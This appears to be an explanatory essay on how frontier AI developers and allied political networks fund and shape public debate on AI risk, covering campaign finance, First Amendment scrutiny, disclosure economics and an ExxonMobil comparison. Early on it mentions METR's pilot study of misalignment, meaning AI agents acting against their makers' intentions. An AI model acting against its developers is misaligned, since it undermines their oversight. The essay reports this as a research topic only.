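# Disclosure and spending rules for AI companies' public advocacy on frontier risk

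## What AI companies say and pay for in the debate on frontier risk

Frontier risk is the chance that the most capable AI models cause very large harm, either through misuse or because people lose control of them. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They take part in the public debate about how dangerous their models are by publishing safety reports, lobbying legislators and sometimes helping to pay for political campaigning. Lawmakers could ban false claims, require companies to publish what they know, require disclosure of who paid for a message, or limit spending. Each kind of rule might leave the public better or worse informed about frontier risk.

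The matter is pressing because the developers hold most of the evidence. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see unreleased models or internal incident records unless a company lets them. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes a pilot study of misalignment (an AI system acting against its makers' intentions) among the AI agents that developers use internally. Such a study needs the developers' consent, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. METR (2026) also relied partly on non-public material from Anthropic when it reviewed the company's argument that its models posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe through automated research.

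AI companies have a financial stake in what the public believes about frontier risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to list their shares, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that argues for tighter campaign finance law. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* contains a mock "risk factors" section for such a listing, in which the company warns investors that its products might end civilisation. It is unclear whether public alarm helps or hurts these companies. Alarm can frighten investors and bring regulation, but it also makes a product sound powerful, and strict rules may burden a rival more.

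### Five kinds of communication

A product claim is a company's factual statement about its own model or safety practice. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared stronger than its top model, Mythos, and that it did not plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Someone with enough access could check statements like these, but the public mostly has to take them on trust.

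Executives' warnings and reassurances are harder to test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that advanced AI leads to an "existential catastrophe" at 10% to 25%, a figure that Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026) repeated just before the November elections. This estimate is a forecast that no test could show to be false today, and people who agree on every fact about Anthropic's models can still disagree about it.

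Issue advertising is paid speech on a public question, such as whether AI needs regulation. In August 2026 Build American AI, a non-profit with about $50 million in cash, announced a data centre campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). On the other side of the debate, Public First Action, which favours stricter AI rules, announced a $15 million project to support Republican politicians who have backed guardrails for AI. More than $7 million of that was for advertising, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

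Direct lobbying means contacting officials about a law. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Its employees objected, and within weeks it had withdrawn its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, describes these events in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

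Some election spending goes through separate organisations, which put their own names on messages for or against a candidate. Think Big, a group funded mainly by technology investors and OpenAI's president, spent $8.2 million in 2026 against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI safety law. Outsiders can trace more money to this kind of communication than to any other.

### How money reaches an advertisement

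A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance. An ordinary PAC (political action committee) can give money directly to candidates, but within tight limits. Anthropic set up an ordinary PAC called AnthroPAC in April 2026, funded by voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

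A social welfare organisation, a non-profit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, may do political work and usually need not name its donors. Election work cannot be its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half of its money on elections, as Transformer explains in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. But an advertisement that praises a politician does not always count towards this limit. Public First Action ran one that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told voters to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, notes that a non-profit that avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat" need only file an annual return stating the total it raised.

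An executive can give money to a super PAC, which passes it to a sister super PAC that buys the advertisement. FEC filings list the giver at each step. If the money goes first to a social welfare organisation, which then pays a super PAC, the filing lists the organisation as the donor, and the public can't trace the money further unless the original giver chooses to come forward.

Money can also be hard to trace on its last step, from super PAC to television station. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, alleges in an FEC complaint that Think Big and a sister committee, American Mission, routed over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence, according to Birnbaum (2026). The allegation concerns who received the money, since the committees' own donors are on file.

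### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC that started in August 2025 and favours light regulation. It is modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, also does communications work for Fairshake.

Four people gave all but about $100,000 of the $75.1 million that Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of political money, counts for the committee of the same name. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025.

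Most of the money that has left the committee has gone to two sister super PACs, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republican ones. Each received $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026 (dates from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*). Each received a further $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The total of $20 million each matches the figure in Koltai's (2026) *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat. Another $3 million went to a state committee in Florida. In October 2026 a late addition, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who support data centres.

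The funding of Build American AI, the network's social welfare organisation, is harder to trace. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, alongside the first payments to the two super PACs. But Leading the Future reported raising $50.3 million that year and holding $39.3 million at year-end. The $11 million difference is enough for two payments of $5 million but not three, so the non-profit's share either came from elsewhere or is not included in those totals. Nobody outside the network can say who supplied the $50 million that Build American AI held in August 2026.

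Published totals for the network differ by tens of millions of dollars. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and by April 2026 it was announcing more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Koltai also gives $125 million and attributes it to FEC filings, but a lower total looks right for the super PAC itself. Koltai finds that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November. If it had raised $125 million, it would have had over $70 million left, yet a memo by its opponents after the election put its balance at $30 million, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). The larger figures probably include the non-profit's money and some pledges. The network claimed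 only $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, when its super PACs had barely begun to spend.

None of the money on file came from OpenAI as a company. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), posted on 1 June, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future was personal, and that the company neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It also said that no outside political group speaks for it.

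Transformer disputes how complete that account is. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the network in 2025. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a text message that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement, and that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

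Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, or he may have been right. FEC filings support OpenAI's account of the super PACs, but they cannot show whether it funded the non-profit, which keeps its donors private. OpenAI could also have influenced the network without paying it. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 in Illinois shortly after OpenAI did, although the network had campaigned a year earlier for a federal law to override state AI rules. The timing is about as consistent with the group adjusting to public opinion as with pressure from OpenAI.

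Brockman has since told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, Stan (2026) reported on 1 October in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. OpenAI employees had objected strongly after the group's campaign against Bores, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated news story published after the election.

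### Public First Action

Public First Action, a social welfare organisation, heads the rival network. Its leaders include the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and it backs three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. The former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads Defending Our Values.

On 30 June 2026 Public First Action said that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had given only $20 million by then. Roughly three quarters of the money therefore came from other donors, whom the organisation does not have to name. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Scripps News later reported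 that half of the $80 million had come from Anthropic, but that compares Anthropic's gifts through July with a total from June. Adding the July gift to the total puts Anthropic's share at about two fifths, and it may be lower if others kept giving.

By Koltai's count, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC by early November. Its first payment on record was $50,000 to Defending Our Values on 24 December 2025. It gave the most in the second quarter of 2026, when Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million. Public First PAC also raises money from individuals, many of them Anthropic staff, and has given about $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values.

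Estimates of the two networks' final spending differ. After the election, Public First claimed more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit put Leading the Future at no less than $54 million. FEC records compiled by Citation Needed list $37.3 million in advertising for or against candidates by Leading the Future's committees. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists only $23.3 million for Public First's network. Late filings may explain some of the gap, and some of it is probably issue advertising, which a non-profit can buy without reporting it as election spending.

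The table separates company money from the personal money of executives, staff and investors.

| Giver | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $20M | 12 February 2026 (announced) |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $20M | 21 July 2026 (announced) |
| Perplexity | Company | Leading the Future | $100,000 | 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | Investor's company | American Mission | $250,000 | 2025 |
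| Marc Andreessen | Investor, personal | Leading the Future | $25M | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz | Investor, personal | Leading the Future | $25M | August 2025 and February 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | OpenAI president and his wife, personal | Leading the Future | $25M | September 2025 |
| Ron Conway | Investor, personal | Think Big | $500,000 | October 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic chief executive, personal | Public First PAC | $1M | May 2026 |
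| Five other Anthropic employees | Personal | Public First PAC | About $2.15M | June 2026 |
| Other donors | Unknown | Public First Action | Roughly $60M | By 30 June 2026 |

Trackers often blur company and individual giving by grouping gifts under the donor's employer. Citation Needed lists $3,154,900 under "Anthropic PBC", although all of it came from Amodei and his colleagues as individuals. The Campaign Legal Center combines the two kinds of giving in one total, saying that developers "like OpenAI and Anthropic", together with named individuals, have given over $180 million. That is about the sum of Anthropic's $40 million and the $140 million that Leading the Future announced for its whole network, including pledges.

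Meta puts company money into elections. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state-level races through its own super PACs.

### The terms of Anthropic's donations

News reports have disagreed about whether Anthropic's $40 million could pay for election advertising. Anthropic has said that the money could not be used this way, but the company was slow to do so.

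Anthropic's announcement of 12 February, *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action* (2026), described a gift to an organisation that would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention elections. On the same day Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and many other outlets assumed much the same. A spokesperson disclosed that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" only in April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

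The announcement of the second gift, *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (2026), has the fullest wording of the restriction. Anthropic wrote that both donations were exclusively for the organisation's "public education and policy mission" and that Public First Action may not spend either of them on influencing federal, state or local candidate elections. The April statement had mentioned only federal elections. Either the terms were always this broad and the spokesperson gave a partial account, or Anthropic widened them later. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), also reports the restriction.

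For two months, the public was mistaken about who was paying for one side's election campaign, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected the mistake. Transformer argues that the confusion probably helped Public First, because politicians and donors believed a very rich company was funding its campaign spending.

Anthropic reserved its money for education, but Public First Action had about $60 million from other donors, more than enough to cover the roughly $24 million it passed to its super PACs. If the tax rule allows election work up to just under half of an organisation's spending, each dollar that Anthropic reserves for education also raises the amount that Public First Action may spend on elections from other donors' gifts. This effect would follow from the rule itself and is not evidence that anyone planned it.

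The terms also cover only those two gifts. Days before the November election, Anthropic gave $900,000 of its own money to Democratic Party committees in California and a voter-turnout group, according to a disclosure filed with the state. The largest part, $525,000, went to the state party, whose spokeswoman said such contributions "help us elect Democrats up and down the ballot".

### What each network says it wants

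Leading the Future commits on its website to "a positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation". Vlasto has described the policy as "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI", in Axios' *Scoop: Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). The stated aim is to avoid a patchwork of state laws. NOTUS calls "national framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws, and the network's earlier advertising for federal preemption (a federal law that overrides state ones) supports that reading. The network has since shifted its position somewhat by endorsing the New York law that Bores wrote.

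In its February announcement, Anthropic described Public First Action's priorities as aims the organisation shares with the politicians it works with. They include transparency about how frontier developers manage risk, export controls on AI chips, targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, a federal framework, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". In a memo after the November election, the organisation set goals for 2027: federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own, support for candidates who favour AI safety, and resistance to the technology industry's campaigns.

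Both sides ask for federal regulation of AI but differ over how strict it should be and whether states may go further. A voter who heard only their slogans would have trouble telling them apart.

### How US courts test rules on this activity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and the Supreme Court extends that protection to spending money on speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court held that the government may not ban or cap what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates. That ruling led to super PACs.

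The justification courts require for a rule depends on what the rule does. Limits on independent political spending face strict scrutiny, which few rules survive. The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Rules that require disclosure of political donors usually face exacting scrutiny, under which the rule must bear a substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest and fit that interest closely. Most restrictions on commercial advertising face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. False or misleading advertising gets no protection.

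A risk report such as Anthropic's is harder to classify as commercial or political speech than a television ad for a chatbot or a congressional candidate. It describes a product to customers and investors, but it also contributes to a debate about regulation. Courts have not settled how to classify it.

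## What it means for public information about AI risk to be good or bad

A rule on company speech can improve public information in one respect and damage it in another. Information about frontier risk is accurate if its factual claims are true and no more confident than the evidence allows. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change a reasonable listener's mind. Its source is traceable if the listener can find out who is speaking and who paid. It is open to reply if people who disagree can examine the evidence and reply to the same audience.

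Public information can fail on any one of these while doing fairly well on the others. Between 1989 and 2004 the oil company Mobil, and then ExxonMobil after its merger with Exxon, bought editorial-style advertisements about climate change in The New York Times. Readers could see which company the advertisements came from, but *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) reports that 81% of those that took a position cast doubt on whether climate change was real and human-caused. By contrast, nobody has shown that any statement in Anthropic's first announcement of its gift to Public First Action was false, but the announcement left out the ban on using the money for elections.

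Even if every job and tax figure in Build American AI's data centre campaign is correct, a viewer in Ohio couldn't find out whose $50 million backed the group. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own name, and its estimates may be sound, but METR needed non-public material to assess the argument behind one of them. A scientist without that access can disagree with the estimate but can't show any flaw in the reasoning.

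A fair test of public information about AI risk is how close people's beliefs come to what they would believe if they could see the company's own evidence, whether that leaves them calm or alarmed. Two people with the same excellent information may still want different laws. Because the company has a stake in what people believe, much depends on when a self-interested speaker will reveal the truth anyway.

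### When silence counts as bad news

Self-interest is sometimes enough to make a seller disclose the truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards, but the label can be vague. If it reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can work this out too, so he writes the true number.

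The same reasoning would apply to a safety test. Suppose a company's model gets a risk score from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), each score is equally likely, and everyone knows the test took place. If companies never published their scores, the public would assume the average, 3, so a company with a 1 or a 2 would do better to publish. Silence would then imply a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so a company with a 3 would publish too. The remaining scores, 4 and 5, average 4.5, so a company with a 4 would also publish. Only a company with a 5 would gain nothing by publishing, and the public could infer its score from its silence.

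Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version. His salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. He can always report everything, so he will withhold data only if buyers then expect a quality at least as high as the full data imply. So E[quality | data] ≤ E[quality | report], whatever the data are. If buyers are rational, both sides have the same mean, the product's average quality. Since the left side never exceeds the right, the two must always be equal. Withholding data therefore gains the salesman nothing, and buyers learn everything that matters to their decision.

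Most of the conditions behind this result don't hold for frontier risk. One condition is that listeners know when the speaker is holding something back. Milgrom's buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", whereas the public had no way of knowing about Anthropic's "Model 2" until the company mentioned it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that when outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any news, the manager publishes good news and withholds bad news.

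The pressure on a company to publish test results weakens quickly as the public becomes less sure that it ran the test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model's risk is high, and the company publishes only reassuring results. If everyone knows that the company ran the test, its silence raises the public's estimate from 30% to 100%. If the public thinks there is only a 50% chance that it ran the test, silence raises the estimate to 46%, which is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50). With a 20% chance, the estimate reaches only 35%. Mandatory safety reports would help partly because everyone would know that a report should exist.

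Tests that sometimes give no clear answer cause a similar problem. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Safety tests on AI models often have unclear results, so a company can often hide bad results the same way.

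Claims also have to be easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with scales can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An AI company's claim that its model poses a low risk of catastrophe is closer to the doctor's. For claims like these, Grossman suggests that the seller guarantee an outcome everyone can observe. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Grossman shows that buyers should then read anything less than a full guarantee as a sign of poor quality.

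Legal liability for harm is the closest thing an AI company has to a guarantee. OpenAI briefly supported an Illinois bill shielding developers from liability, but this is only weak evidence that its models are unsafe, because almost any company would like protection from lawsuits, whatever its products are like. Liability also stops working as a guarantee for the worst harms, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and most of the victims would never have been its customers.

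Listeners may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, had players with private information decide whether to disclose it to others. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, much as theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Unlike shoppers, voters deciding about rare disasters do not get that kind of feedback.

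Audiences also have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's many pieces of data, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sophisticated buyer then assumes that the unreported data are no better than the worst he has heard. A thirty-second advertisement has room for perhaps one fact about a model, and a viewer who doesn't make a similar assumption will take that fact as typical.

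### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman's apple seller can be vague but can't lie, whereas Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a speaker whose statements nobody can verify, a situation economists call cheap talk. The speaker knows a number, such as how risky a model is, and the listener chooses a response that affects both of them. In equilibrium the speaker reports only which range the number falls in.

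A standard example shows how coarse the company's report is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants regulation exactly as strict as the risk, and the company wants it 0.1 laxer. The company can send one of two messages, "lower" if the risk is below 0.7 and "higher" if it is above. If the public hears "lower", it sets regulation at 0.35, the midpoint between 0 and 0.7. If it hears "higher", it sets regulation at 0.85. The company switches messages at 0.7 because at that risk it wants regulation of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both outcomes. A company with a risk of 0.65 therefore calls its model "lower" risk, and a public that understands the game learns only that the risk is below 0.7.

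If the company wants regulation laxer by 0.25 or more, the switching point moves to the top of the scale. The company then says "lower" whatever the truth is, and the public learns nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are exactly opposed can convey nothing useful.

Statements about frontier risk fall somewhere between verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, and cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the ends of a continuum, with lies that carry some penalty in between. An AI company that misreports a test score risks a lawsuit or a leak from its own staff. A company that calls its model "low risk" takes much less of a chance, because the phrase has no agreed meaning.

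### What a listener should make of "risk is low"

Suppose a listener believes there is a 30% chance that a model's risk is high, and then hears the company say "risk is low". The company is self-interested, so it would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false.

Out of 1,000 such worlds, risk is high in 300, and the company says "risk is low" in 180 of those. Risk is low in the other 700, and the company says so in 665. The listener therefore hears the reassurance in 845 worlds, and risk is high in 180 of them, so the listener should put the probability of high risk at 180 ÷ 845, or about 21%.

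If the listener mistakes the speaker for an independent expert, the estimate changes. Such an expert would also say "risk is low" in 95% of the worlds where that is true, but in only 10% of those where it is false. That is 665 of the 700 low-risk worlds and 30 of the 300 high-risk worlds, so the listener would put the probability of high risk at 30 ÷ 695, or about 4%.

The words and the risk are the same in both cases, so the listener's estimate is about five times too low only because they are mistaken about who is speaking. That error can change a decision. Someone who backs costly safeguards whenever the chance of high risk exceeds 10% would support them at 21% and oppose them at 4%. The company can cause this error without lying, since its reassurance is true in 665 of the 845 worlds where it gives one.

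Too much cynicism also does harm, though less here. A listener who assumes that companies always say "risk is low" stays at 30% and ignores the information the statement carried.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often AI companies call a high risk low. But the error is in the same direction for any company that is more likely than an expert to do so. Researchers have separately studied whether people adjust their beliefs when they learn who paid for a message, using experiments on payer labels.

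### Whether rivals correct each other

If one company hides a danger, a competitor might expose it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant facts. They assume that the speakers' information is verifiable. A strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and what the speakers want may not need competition. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, competition is generally not enough, though it can make up for those weaknesses if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to serve the speakers' welfare. Otherwise the decision-maker needs both competition and a good deal of scepticism.

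Frontier developers compete for customers, but their interests are not very opposed on risk. A scandal about one company's model could bring rules and lawsuits on all of them. They also know little about each other's unreleased systems, so Anthropic, for example, couldn't report an incident inside OpenAI.

The two political networks are more sharply opposed, but they disagree about laws and candidates, and neither tests frontier models. A voter who follows both will hear good arguments against each side's policies and still know little about whether a particular model is dangerous. Employees, journalists and outside evaluators have more reason to contradict a company about its models, but evaluators like METR see internal systems only when the company agrees.

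More speakers can even leave the public worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that the effect depends on which action is costly. If hiding or falsifying information is costly, then under some conditions each speaker reveals more when others do. If publishing is costly, each speaker reveals less when others reveal more, and adding another source may leave the listener worse off. Publishing is costly for AI companies because a detailed account of a model's abilities could help competitors or criminals. At present they face little penalty for concealment unless someone finds out, which puts them in the second, less promising case.

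### Playing risk down and playing it up

Critics accuse AI companies both of exaggerating risk and of playing it down. The second charge is made most strongly in an open letter of June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems, have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and can't all be relied on to share what they know. The signatories' experience inside the companies gives them some authority, but they described incentives and gave no example of a danger that a company had concealed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

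Lobbying provides firmer evidence of something narrower. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for AI regulation. OpenAI said it had given officials, at their request, an overview of how it deployed such systems safely. The episode shows that OpenAI sought lighter rules than its public tone suggested. It doesn't show that OpenAI thought GPT-3 was dangerous, and GPT-3 probably wasn't.

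David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the opposite charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of fear-mongering as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to its own advantage. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Andrew Ng had said that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Critics can also cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse. OpenAI released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it had described the delay as an experiment in releasing models in stages, and a company can take a precaution that proves unnecessary without having exaggerated the risk.

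Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but a weaker one to the suspicion that strict rules would burden large rivals that have invested less in safety, because the exemption doesn't cover those rivals.

Both charges could be true of a single company. It might gain by warning that advanced AI is dangerous, which makes the technology sound powerful, while assuring customers that its own model is safe. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than either kind of statement, but they can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic gave up revenue by not releasing Model 2, but announcing the model also showed investors what the company could build.

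A listener who doesn't know which way a company leans loses a lot of information. Suppose the numbers from the earlier example still hold, but there is also a company with the opposite habit, which says "risk is high" 95% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Every speaker in this example says either "low" or "high", and the listener starts at 30% in each case.

| Who the listener believes is speaking | Chance that risk is high after hearing "low" | Chance that risk is high after hearing "high" |
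|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 4% | 89% |
| Company that plays risk down | 21% | 77% |
| Company that plays risk up | 5% | 40% |
| Company equally likely to lean either way | 17% | 47% |

An admission against interest is strong evidence. When a company known for playing risk down says that its model is dangerous, a listener who thought this 30% likely should now think it 77% likely. The same statement from a company that plays risk up justifies only 40%. Someone who learns that a message came from Anthropic, but knows nothing about Anthropic's motives, still can't tell which update to make.

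### ExxonMobil's private knowledge and public messages

No outsider has been able to compare what AI companies believe privately about risk with what they tell the public. Researchers were able to make that comparison for ExxonMobil because journalists published some of its internal documents in 2015.

Supran and Oreskes collected 187 documents on climate change from 1977 to 2014 and sorted them by how easily the public could get them: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference reports, and 36 newspaper advertisements. They recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused, that it was serious, and that it could be solved. One of them coded every document. Both then separately coded a random 36, and they agreed 89% of the time on a document's overall position on whether climate change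 was real and human-caused.

To allow for honest uncertainty, Supran and Oreskes excused doubts about whether the world was warming in any document published by 1990, and doubts about human responsibility in any published by 1995. The United Nations' climate science panel first reached each conclusion in those years. They still found that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused, compared with 12% of the advertisements. Of the 187 documents, 24 discussed the danger that fossil fuel assets would lose their value, and none of those 24 was an advertisement.

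Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, then asked how accurate the company's private knowledge was. They searched its internal documents and scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections in 12 of them, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16. Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% of the projections matched the temperatures that followed, within statistical uncertainty. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, in line with those of academic and government scientists at the time. Company scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The company meanwhile stressed uncertainty and disparaged climate models in public.

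ExxonMobil had rejected the charge of suppressing research before the 2017 study appeared. It listed more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists, said that its accusers had cherry-picked statements, and invited people to read the documents. This defence is partly right, since the papers were public, and Supran and Oreskes credit the company with advancing climate science. They object that the company told newspaper readers something different from what its scientists told specialists. ExxonMobil attacked the study straight away, according to *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again* (Mulvey, 2017), a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The argument continued until at least October 2020, when the journal published *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran, 2020).

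The 2017 comparison treats Exxon, Mobil and the merged company as one speaker, but the advertisements before the 1999 merger were Mobil's and the internal documents came mostly from Exxon. Some of the gap between 80% and 12% may therefore reflect differences between the two companies. The 2023 study avoids most of this problem by testing only projections from Exxon and ExxonMobil. Two of its three authors disclose that they had given expert input in lawsuits against oil companies. They are interested speakers too, but anyone can check the study's calculations against published documents and temperature records.

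AI companies are harder to study than Exxon. Forty years of temperature records could show that Exxon's forecasts were good, but no similar record exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Exxon's internal evidence also became public only 38 years after its scientists began warning executives. Still, much of the 2017 study's design doesn't require leaked documents. Researchers could code AI companies' technical risk reports, executives' speeches, lobbying letters and paid advertising, and check whether the companies describe the risk differently to larger audiences.

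## How companies differ from political candidates

The United States already has detailed rules for people who spend money to win over the public: its rules on election campaigns. Many people who want to restrain AI companies' advocacy start from those rules and reason by analogy:

1. Candidates and their backers pay to influence a decision that belongs to the public, and they gain if it goes their way.
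2. That is why the law may restrict how they raise and spend money.
3. AI companies also pay to influence a public decision, how to regulate AI, and they also gain if it goes their way.
4. The law may therefore restrict AI companies' advocacy in the same way.

The Campaign Legal Center argues that a very small group of companies, executives and investors is drowning out everyone else in a debate about its own regulation. It wants fuller donor disclosure, real separation between outside spenders and candidates, and ultimately an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending.

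Candidates and AI companies both campaign in their own interest, but so do unions and trade associations that advertise about taxes or tariffs, and US law does not restrict most of their spending. The argument for regulating AI companies like candidates is therefore weakest in its claim that the law restricts candidates because they are self-interested.

### What the law asks of candidates

In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress limited both gifts and spending in federal elections. An individual could give a candidate at most $1,000 per election and give at most $25,000 a year in total. Nobody could independently spend more than $1,000 a year for or against a particular candidate. The law also capped how much candidates could spend from their own money and overall. In 1976 the Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Valeo* decision upheld the limits on gifts and struck down the limits on spending.

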